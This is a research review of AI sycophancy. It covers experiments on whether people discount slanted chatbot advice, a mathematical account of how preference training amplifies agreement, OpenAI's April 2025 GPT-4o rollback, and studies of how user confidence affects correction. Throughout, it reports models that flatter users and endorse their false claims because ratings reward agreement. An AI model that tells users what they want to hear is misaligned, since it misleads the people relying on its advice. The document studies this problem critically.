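| £100 | £100 | £550 and £350 | £575 and £375 | £200 |
| £100 | £0 | £550 and £350 | £625 and £325 | £300 |
| £200 | £100 | £650 and £250 | £625 and £325 | £300 |
| £300 | £100 | £750 and £150 | £675 and £275 | £400 |
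| £400 | £100 | £850 and £50 | £725 and £225 | £500 |

If the slant is larger than the tenants expect, they converge less, and they move further apart once the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the original gap, which is £200 here. In the model, the more sycophantic assistant had less effect on the gap because participants corrected only for the slant they were used to.

### Whether people really discount the slant

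Tenants who expect no slant still end up closer together than they started. The hopeful tenant hears £550, below their own £700, and the gloomy one hears £350, above their own £300. Both take these figures at face value and move towards the middle. Convergence therefore doesn't prove that people discount the slant.

The experiment's two main averages fit either account. If participants expected exactly the default assistant's slant, the formula reproduces both averages with w at about 0.21. If they expected no slant, and the true slant grew in proportion to the 29 and 59 points measured in the conversations, the formula reproduces them with w at about 0.38. Choosing between the accounts requires knowing how much slant participants expected, but the paper reports no measure of this.

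Conlon and Schwardmann cite users' experience with AI as evidence that they discount the slant. With the default assistant, the gap narrowed by 0.26 among people who used AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used them less. They suggest that less frequent users underestimate the slant. But in their model, such users should also converge less with the more sycophantic assistant, and by the same amount. With that assistant, the gap narrowed by 0.03 in both groups.

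A simpler explanation is that frequent users give AI advice more weight. This increases convergence with the default assistant but makes little difference with the more sycophantic one, where the information in the advice increases convergence about as much as the unexpected slant reduces it. Frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful, which fits this explanation. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out discounting, but they don't favour it.

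Other studies suggest that people know in general that chatbots slant their advice but judge the size of the slant poorly, so they can't tell how much to discount. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority couldn't tell the two apart. Yet when interviewers asked about chatbots in everyday life, a dozen of them described a chatbot contradicting itself to keep agreeing.

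The slant may also not have a single size that users can learn. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a company can gain from sycophancy even when nobody rewards agreement. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, a company whose assistant is less reliable than advertised can protect the assistant's reputation by keeping its answers close to what users already believe. The slant then varies by topic, because the assistant's reliability does. The paper also cites a finding that when users claim to be experts, models adopt their wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. A user who learned from maths questions how much to discount the assistant's advice would then discount it too little on legal questions.

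*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing discounting directly. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner did. But they weren't reliably less sure that they had been in the right, or reliably more willing to make amends.

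If people discounted advice as the model describes, those who learned to expect more slant should have been less influenced. The estimates are still consistent with a small effect, a fall in self-righteousness of up to about 0.19 standard deviations. The banner also didn't indicate how strong the slant was. Still, it changed what people thought of the adviser without clearly changing how the advice influenced them, which the discounting view does not easily explain.

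### What an average over short chats can hide

Choices can converge on average while some people are misled. In the default assistant's conversations, each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of arguments supporting the user was associated with about 0.12 standard deviations less convergence. If the relationship is linear, convergence disappears when about 79% of the arguments support the user, and a completely one-sided conversation is associated with a gap about 0.26 standard deviations wider than no chat. These figures are only a rough guide, because people who defended their leaning firmly may have drawn more supporting arguments from the assistant and also been harder to move. The paper doesn't estimate how many individuals ended up worse off than they would have alone.

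Choices are also weaker evidence about the feedback loop than confidence is. The more sycophantic assistant did not make people's choices diverge, but it pushed their beliefs about which direction was right further apart, by 0.12 standard deviations. Someone may send the same sum to the stranger yet be surer that it was right, and so might be harder to correct later.

It is also unclear whether confidence rose by the right amount. With the default assistant, people made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer and became more certain, but the two changes are on different scales and can't be compared directly. The researchers collected the answers needed to test calibration but don't report the test. The results for the more sycophantic assistant are less reassuring. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its effect on errors shrank to 0.04, indistinguishable from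 zero, while certainty rose by 0.17.

The conversations were short, and each concerned a new decision. Conlon and Schwardmann partly address these limits. When they removed the instruction to be brief, the assistant's first replies doubled in length, but the share of supporting arguments stayed about the same. The effect on choices was also similar in the first five tasks and the last five, so it didn't grow over an hour. But nobody returned repeatedly to the same belief, as users in the simulated spirals do.

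The experiment had no impartial assistant. Its two assistants differed by about 15 percentage points in the share of supporting arguments and by 0.18 standard deviations in convergence. Extending that trend to an assistant that gave equal numbers of arguments for each side suggests convergence of about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the default assistant. On this rough estimate, sycophancy reduced convergence by more than a third, although an impartial adviser wouldn't always split its arguments evenly.

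In the discounting model, by contrast, a slant that users expect does them no harm on average, and removing it without warning would cause new errors. If the chatbot told both tenants £450 and they still corrected for a slant of £100, they would end up at £525 and £425, closer together than the evidence warrants.

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity, such as politics or conflicts between groups. They also question how well existing studies of such subjects apply to ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts compared a sycophantic assistant with one designed to avoid sycophancy, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with no assistant. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, standard models didn't affect attitudes, but models given special instructions sometimes did.

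### Whether competition will make assistants more agreeable

Even if today's assistants mostly inform people, competition for users could make later ones more slanted. To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading products of September 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the default assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies to short questions about economic decisions, so it can't show how the models behave late in a long conversation.

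Participants' responses also suggest that users don't want more sycophancy, though the effects are tiny. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default one. About 65% of participants wanted to keep the chatbot they had just used. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, but the difference was only marginally significant.

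People might also turn to AI for exactly the decisions in which it misleads them. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather discuss the current task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. They preferred to discuss complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and were less keen to discuss moral ones. The default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.20 whether or not people had wanted to discuss the task.

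This evidence covers only increases in sycophancy, so it doesn't show that users would welcome less. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study were less satisfied with an assistant that put accuracy first. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level of agreement users like best. If so, user demand would keep sycophancy from rising much further, but it would also give companies little reason to reduce it.

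## The view that user approval trains assistants to agree

Users can make assistants more likely to agree with them without choosing a more agreeable product. When the tenant gives a thumbs-up to an answer that took their side, the developer may use that rating to train the next version. On the third view of the loop, most of the harm builds up through this training.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the problem to timing. People can rate an answer as soon as they read it, but the results of advice may take weeks to appear. The tenant rates the chat long before finding out whether the landlord will give way. Because training needs plentiful feedback, it relies mostly on immediate ratings rather than later outcomes. Companies that charge by usage, or that want users to return, also have a commercial reason to favour answers that please users immediately.

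### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence from preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. A language model compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model using only these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in pairs it had not seen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but truthfulness helped too.

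Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. They had it score answers to users who each believed one of 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the agreeing answer, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

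Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers had an earlier model generate up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't be its only source.

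More recent evidence suggests that raters' overall preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

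Much of this preference was also appropriate. When users made a correct factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether ratings reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who is rating and what they are judging.

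Even appropriate ratings could cause problems. A reward model trained on ratings from many correct users who reward agreement may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the ratings to test it.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically how a preference for agreement affects an assistant. Suppose that, before this training, a base model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), and that a reward model gives the answer a score r(x,y). Developers want answers with high rewards, but they don't want the assistant to move too far from the base model. The ideal solution to this trade-off is

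π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(βr(x,y)) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This kind of training makes the base model's high-reward answers more common and its low-reward answers rarer, without creating new answers.

Now let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the share of answers that endorse the belief by

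Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(βr) than the others. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. Training can therefore increase agreement even if nobody rewards falsehood as such, as long as agreement is correlated with whatever earns reward.

For example, suppose that 30% of the base model's answers agree with a false claim, and that agreement earns one extra unit of reward. At strength 1, each agreeing answer gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one. The share that agrees rises to

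0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54%

If only 1% of the base answers agree, the same calculation gives 2.7%. A base model that knows a subject well and rarely endorses the false claim is therefore fairly safe at this strength. A model that wavers is much easier to push. Stronger optimisation reduces this protection:

| Share of base answers that agree | After training at strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 3 |
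|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |

If a developer trained each new version from the previous one at strength 1, with the same reward, agreement would move one column to the right each time.

The extra reward for agreement comes from people's comparisons of answers. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))), where r_a and r_b are the answers' rewards. If the agreeing answer's reward is one unit higher, people choose it 73% of the time. If they choose it only 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At strength 5, this smaller difference has the same effect as a full unit at strength 1, and again raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

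For the general case, Shapira and colleagues pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one. For each pair, they convert the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If the reward model reproduces people's preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if this gap is positive and falls if it is negative. If the reward model makes errors, a large enough bias towards agreement still produces a positive gap.

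Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the absurd answers score so badly that its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction. Very weak optimisation would reduce agreement. Above a strength of about 0.1, however, optimisation would increase it, because training would remove the absurd answers and multiply the plausible ones, which are harder to recognise as false. Shapira and colleagues prove that whether optimisation increases or reduces agreement can depend on its strength in this way.

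### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user had either added a wrong guess or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and three publicly available reward models scored them. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the accurate answers had the higher average on the rest.

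The researchers next tested whether this gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Some match was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But a different model wrote the answers in this test, so the gap wasn't just a quirk of the first model's writing. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

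The figure of 30% to 40% is a poor guide to commercial assistants, because the largest of the three reward models had about seven billion parameters and developers often use much larger ones. The two sets of instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so if the agreeing answers were warmer or more assertive, the reward models may have favoured them for their tone.

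Some evidence comes from the full training pipelines of openly published models. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about personal choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. In some prompts, the user first said that they had settled on Luna. In all four pipelines Parikh examined, the training after the base model increased the effect of this statement. In OLMo 3.1 32B, one stage of training on preference comparisons raised the effect from 19 to 42 percentage points. However, these comparisons needn't come from human raters, and agreeing about a cat's name isn't an error. The result therefore supports the claim that preference training increases deference more than the claim that human approval increases false agreement.

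### When the person who asks also rates the answer

Raters may reward agreement because it seems kind, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it and think a correction is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared belief matters much, the bias toward agreement will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

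If they are right, overconfident users would matter most. Suppose people choose the answer they think is correct with a probability equal to their confidence. In the formula above, a user who is 60% sure of a false claim gives agreement an advantage of 0.4 units of reward, while a user who is 90% sure gives it 2.2 units. If 30% of base answers agree, training at strength 1 raises agreement to 39% with ratings from the first user and to 79% with ratings from the second. Ratings from independent people who recognise the correct answer 70% of the time would reduce agreement to about 16%.

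If raters have a fixed bias towards agreement, training pushes assistants to agree, but there is no feedback loop because the assistants don't affect the raters. A loop forms if agreement makes users more confident in their mistakes and they then rate the next correction lower.

Existing data give mixed hints about the conjecture. The preference for agreement with mistaken moral or personal claims was largest in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. But the overall preference for agreement was smaller there than in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers act as the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a stronger preference for agreeable answers when users had shown little openness to disagreement. This fits the conjecture, but users who are closed to disagreement can still be right.

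Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between answers that agreed with a misconception and answers that corrected it with an explanation. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves. They mostly preferred the corrections, even without internet access, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Independent raters may therefore reduce the bias toward agreement without removing it, particularly if they know no more about the subject than the user does.

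### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is the best-known case in which user ratings may have made an assistant more sycophantic. OpenAI described what happened in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

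For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. In its second post, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

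OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason. User approval therefore contributed to the reward during training and also helped decide which version the public received. A developer who stops training on ratings could still select for agreement by releasing whichever version trial users like best.

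The episode is real-world evidence for the training view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the posts include no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. They also don't show whether overconfident users gave the ratings that mattered.

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction addresses the timing problem that Anderson and colleagues describe, but only if users eventually learn how the advice turned out. A tenant who never finds out that the chatbot was wrong may stay satisfied for years.

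### How developers used ratings in 2026

Developers' public documents don't make clear what role, if any, user ratings now play in training. In the data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes how reinforcement learning improves the model's reasoning and helps it follow the company's policies, but doesn't mention user ratings.

Anthropic has described a training method that doesn't use users' ratings to compare answers. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios for training. The model produced two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against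 the company's written principles.

Anthropic used user feedback differently, as a source of conversations. Users share a conversation with the company when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic selected those in which older models had been sycophantic and had a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, continue them. In relationship guidance, the new model was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two versions, so it can't tell how much the new training contributed.

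According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's consumer terms let it train on conversations that users have rated, even if those users have opted out of training. But this permission doesn't mean that Anthropic uses the thumbs-up itself as a reward.

Replacing human raters with AI graders doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with each set of criteria. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. This difference was small but grew throughout training.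 The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause this problem. When they used 20 randomly chosen values instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar finding about conversations in which reliance on AI could disempower people. Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than usual, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage such conversations.

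### What could hold the training loop back

One objection to the training view is that developers also train against sycophancy, and Parikh's results suggest that this has had some effect. Older models tended to agree more often when a user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the question was neutral, while newer models tended to agree less often. This reversal appeared in five of the six model families Parikh followed over time. None of the four open pipelines produced it, so commercial developers may have added a training step that those pipelines lack.

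But the newer models resisted only a particular wording of the user's preference. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before a neutral question raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, and by 24 points on average across all of them. A company that tests only the wording it trained against could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including when an assistant expresses it only through its choice of facts.

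Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy between 2024 and 2026, which also counts against a runaway loop. Ratings could still be pushing models toward sycophancy if developers' countermeasures are balancing that pressure. In that case, sycophancy might rise again if developers relaxed their efforts.

Developers can also base rewards on facts instead of approval. If a program can check a proof or run code, it can reward a correct answer whatever the user thinks. Shapira and colleagues treat a preference for agreement in such a system as a fault in the checker. This protection is strongest against false claims that a program can test, and much weaker against selective evidence like the tenant's, because a checker would find no false statement in it.

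Obvious flattery can damage a company's reputation. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, partly in response to user feedback. But selective evidence is harder for users to notice, and in Cheng and Reshidi's model it can even protect the reputation of an unreliable assistant. Reducing flattery can also hurt a company's reputation. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when their assistant was too affirming, and complained again when it became colder.

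## Whether a confident mistake is less likely to be corrected

An assistant can correct a user's mistake only if it objects and the user accepts the objection. If the assistant objects to half of a user's mistakes and the user accepts half of the objections, only a quarter of the mistakes are corrected. The user's confidence could lower either share. If a tenant writes "I'm certain this deduction is unlawful" instead of "I have a feeling it might be", the assistant may agree more readily, or it may object just as often but the tenant may be less likely to accept the objection.

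### What makes an assistant adopt a false claim

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 42,608 factual questions with short, checkable answers. The researchers asked each question with no user opinion, with a correct one, and with an incorrect one, wording the opinions in 21 ways. With no opinion, the models answered about 57% of the questions correctly.

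The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert caused the next largest fall, 16 points. How sure the user sounded also mattered, since "I am not very sure" had the least influence of all the wordings, whether the user was right or wrong.

The "we" result may overstate deference. Seo and colleagues warn that this wording attributes the opinion to the model too, so the model may be continuing a scenario in which "we" think X. They also tested a version that ended "What do you think the answer is?" The expert wording had the second-largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points, so this version can't have lowered it by more than that. At least 13 of the 29 points therefore depend on the "we" in the final question.

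Saying "I am very sure" also caused a drop of at most 16 points. Whether the user sounded sure or unsure made less difference when the user was wrong than when the user was right.

Claims of expertise, authority over the model and social pressure mattered little. Accuracy varied by no more than two points between versions of each. A wrong opinion still did harm, but about as much from a self-declared novice as from a self-declared expert. Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stronger effects of authority partly because their questions were open to dispute. The tenant's legal question is closer to that kind.

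Larger models gave up correct answers less often when the user was wrong, although most of the improvement came between one and ten billion parameters. But when a model had answered wrongly on its own and the user then gave the same or a different wrong answer, the model corrected itself only about 10% of the time, with no consistent trend by size.

A likely reason is that resisting only requires a model to keep an answer it already has, while recovering requires it to find one it couldn't produce before. Larger models have learned more answers firmly, which helps them resist. But the questions they still get wrong are likely to be harder, and the user's wrong suggestion doesn't help them recover. When the user suggested the correct answer, the models adopted it on about 53% of the questions they had got wrong. That makes the assistant more accurate, but a user who was already right only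 gets their own answer back.

Models deferred to users most on the hardest science questions, where users would most need a second opinion. When the user was wrong, models gave up 47% of their correct answers on these questions, compared with 11% on the easiest.

### Degrees of certainty

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, varied certainty in finer steps. They used questions without a settled answer, including personal conflicts, public debates and choices between two pieces of writing. For each question, the user either favoured answer A or opposed it, with a certainty that ranged from "maybe" to "certain". Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

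S = log₁₀[P(A | user favours A) / P(A | user opposes A)]

A score of 0 means the user's view makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model chooses A ten times as often when the user favours it.

Across six models, scores generally rose as the user expressed more certainty, most consistently when the user phrased the view as a command. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two texts, its score rose from 0.28 (about twice as often) to 1.83 (about 68 times as often). Plain statements had a smaller effect. On personal conflicts, Mistral Large 3's score rose from 0.54 (about 3.5 times as often) to 0.70 (about 5 times as often).

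The ratio of 68 makes the effect look larger than it is, because such a ratio becomes very large when the model hardly ever chooses A against the user's wishes. Some of the effect may also come from the model obeying a command rather than deferring to a confident person.

Users who sound sure can also get less agreement. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an answer less than half as often when the user was certain of it as when the user was certain of the opposite. Parikh found a related pattern in the yes-or-no questions about personal choices. Of 106 models, 103 agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", and the average gap was 27 points. Part of this gap arises because a model can honestly say that either name might be better. The gap was still 21 points with "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which largely avoids that problem.

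Models don't always agree less when a user sounds sure, since nearly all the same models agreed more with a user who had "settled on" Luna. The form of the request may matter more than how certain the user sounds.

### A trace of the user's opinion inside the network

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how a stated opinion changes a model's internal processing. They gave seven older models of about seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

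Claiming to be an expert rather than a beginner changed this rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. Grammatical person mattered more, as wording that began with "I" produced an average of 13.6% more agreement than wording that attributed the same belief to someone else.

A language model processes text in successive layers. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues estimated which answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. When the prompt contained no user opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed between about layers 16 and 19. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, that preference never became strong, and the user's answer became the preferred one at around layer 19. First-person opinions also changed the state of the final layers more than third-person ones did. The model's internal states largely overlapped for users presented as beginners and as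 experts, which fits the finding that claimed expertise had little effect.

The researchers then copied Llama's internal state from a run without the opinion into a run with it. This cut the model's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap produced agreement in runs without the opinion. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, where a change almost replaces the answer itself, so the test gives little evidence of where the deference begins. It also compares only opinion with no opinion, so it can't distinguish the effect of a confident user from that of a hesitant one.

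### From open models to commercial assistants

Today's leading assistants are probably harder to sway with a wrong claim than these results suggest. Seo and colleagues tested no commercial models and told theirs to answer in a word or phrase without reasoning. Wang and colleagues used models that are older and much smaller than current products. In the *SWAY* measurements, the three Claude models were generally harder to sway than the other three. The open pipelines that Parikh examined are also more easily swayed by "right?" than many newer commercial models.

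The evidence that current assistants also respond to a user's belief is strong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, which included leading commercial models, every model agreed with and flattered participants on average. Whether assistants respond more when the user sounds surer is much less certain, and Parikh's results suggest that they can respond less.

### How much weight people give to advice

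Psychologists usually measure reliance on numerical advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose the tenant expects to get £700 of the deposit back, an independent adviser says £450, and the tenant settles on £620. The first two figures are £250 apart and the tenant moved £80 towards the adviser's, so the weight is 80/250, or 0.32.

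Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates usually reduces the error, so a common benchmark is to give advice a weight of 0.5. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that most advice received less weight than this. The average weight was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

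Sycophancy shrinks the correction before the tenant discounts it. If the chatbot shifts its estimate towards the tenant's and gives £550, a tenant who applies the same weight of 0.32 lowers their estimate by only £48, to £652.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations for why people discount advice. They may stick too closely to the first number they thought of, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A chatbot that explains its answer reduces the second problem. In three experiments reported in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) found that people discounted advice more when they were confident in their first estimate and had little trust in the adviser. They discounted it less on hard tasks, where they felt less sure. But people also make more mistakes on hard tasks, so they have good reason to listen to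 advice.

In experiments reported in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen and rated their confidence, then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence and decided again. To distinguish sensible caution from excessive self-reliance, the researchers calculated the best decision possible with the information each person had. People gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, even when they knew how accurate they and the adviser usually were. Their decisions fell especially far short of the best possible when they had better advisers. Telling a confident user how often the assistant is right may therefore not be enough to get a mistake corrected.

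### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) directly studied overconfidence. In the study, 249 people worked on logic questions with help from an AI system that was right on four questions out of six. They answered each question, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

| | Overrated their score | Judged it accurately | Underrated it |
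|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Adopted the AI's correct answer after a mistake of their own | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Final accuracy | 45% | 61% | 72% |

The gap in the second row is large, but overconfidence didn't necessarily cause it. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts good advice and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets two. Only the second counts as having overrated their score, even though both were equally confident. Rejecting good advice therefore helps put people in the first column.

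He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that explained their mistakes. The 50 people who had overrated themselves then judged their own performance more accurately, but their switching rate rose only from 31% to 36%, which could be chance. Their use of correct advice rose from 24% to 36%, which also missed the study's strict threshold for significance. These gains may have happened without the tutorial, because people selected for a bad first round tend to do better in the next one. Consistent with this explanation, those who had underrated themselves got worse. The tutorial is therefore weak evidence that reducing overconfidence makes people more likely to take advice.

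An objection may still affect people who reject it. *To Err Is AI! (2024)* reports that people's confidence clearly fell when an AI system disagreed with their first decision. A tenant who keeps the same opinion but feels less sure may look for other advice, so counting only changed answers could understate the effect of objections.

### Confident teams that overruled AI

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. On the questions where people and AI worked together, each human team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards.

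Only 7.7% of teams' final answers differed from both AI agents' answers, although the figure was 44.4% for highly confident teams. Cases where the team was wrong and at least one agent was right are more informative. The next table shows how often the team failed to adopt the correct answer in those cases.

| | Neither agent had repeated the team's mistake | One agent had repeated it |
|---|---|---|
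| Confident team | 8.3% of 157 cases | 81% of 21 cases |
| Unsure team | 0.7% of 810 cases | 30% of 10 cases |

Confident teams missed more corrections in both columns, but they still accepted about 92% of corrections when no agent had supported the mistake. An agent's support for the mistake made a much bigger difference than the team's confidence. Of the 39 corrections that teams missed, 20 were among the 31 cases in which one agent had repeated the mistake.

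Sycophancy creates a similar situation. Independent agents seldom repeated a team's mistake, but an assistant that responds to the user's opinion would repeat the user's mistake more often. A tenant who consults only one chatbot would also have no second agent to offer the correct answer.

The right-hand column contains few cases, however, and the study didn't assign confidence at random. The unsure group probably also includes teams that had no answer to defend. In the cases that Gor and colleagues tabulate, confident teams had started with the right answer 78% of the time and unsure teams 4% of the time. These figures leave out mistakes that neither agent could correct, but the difference is large enough to show that confident teams often had good reason to trust themselves.

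### Confidence apart from error

A model may agree with a user's false belief even when the user doesn't sound confident. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain "I believe" was enough. Confidence can make the problem worse, and a rough calculation shows by how much.

Suppose an unsure tenant has a false belief, and the assistant is as accurately as it would be if the tenant had given no opinion, which means it answers correctly 57% of the time in the experiment by Seo and colleagues. If the tenant accepts 58% of these corrections, like the people in the logic experiment who judged their scores accurately, the conversation removes 33% of such mistakes. For a very confident tenant, suppose the assistant's accuracy falls to 41%, the largest fall the results allow. If this tenant accepts 27% of corrections, like the people who overrated themselves, the conversation removes 11% of such mistakes.

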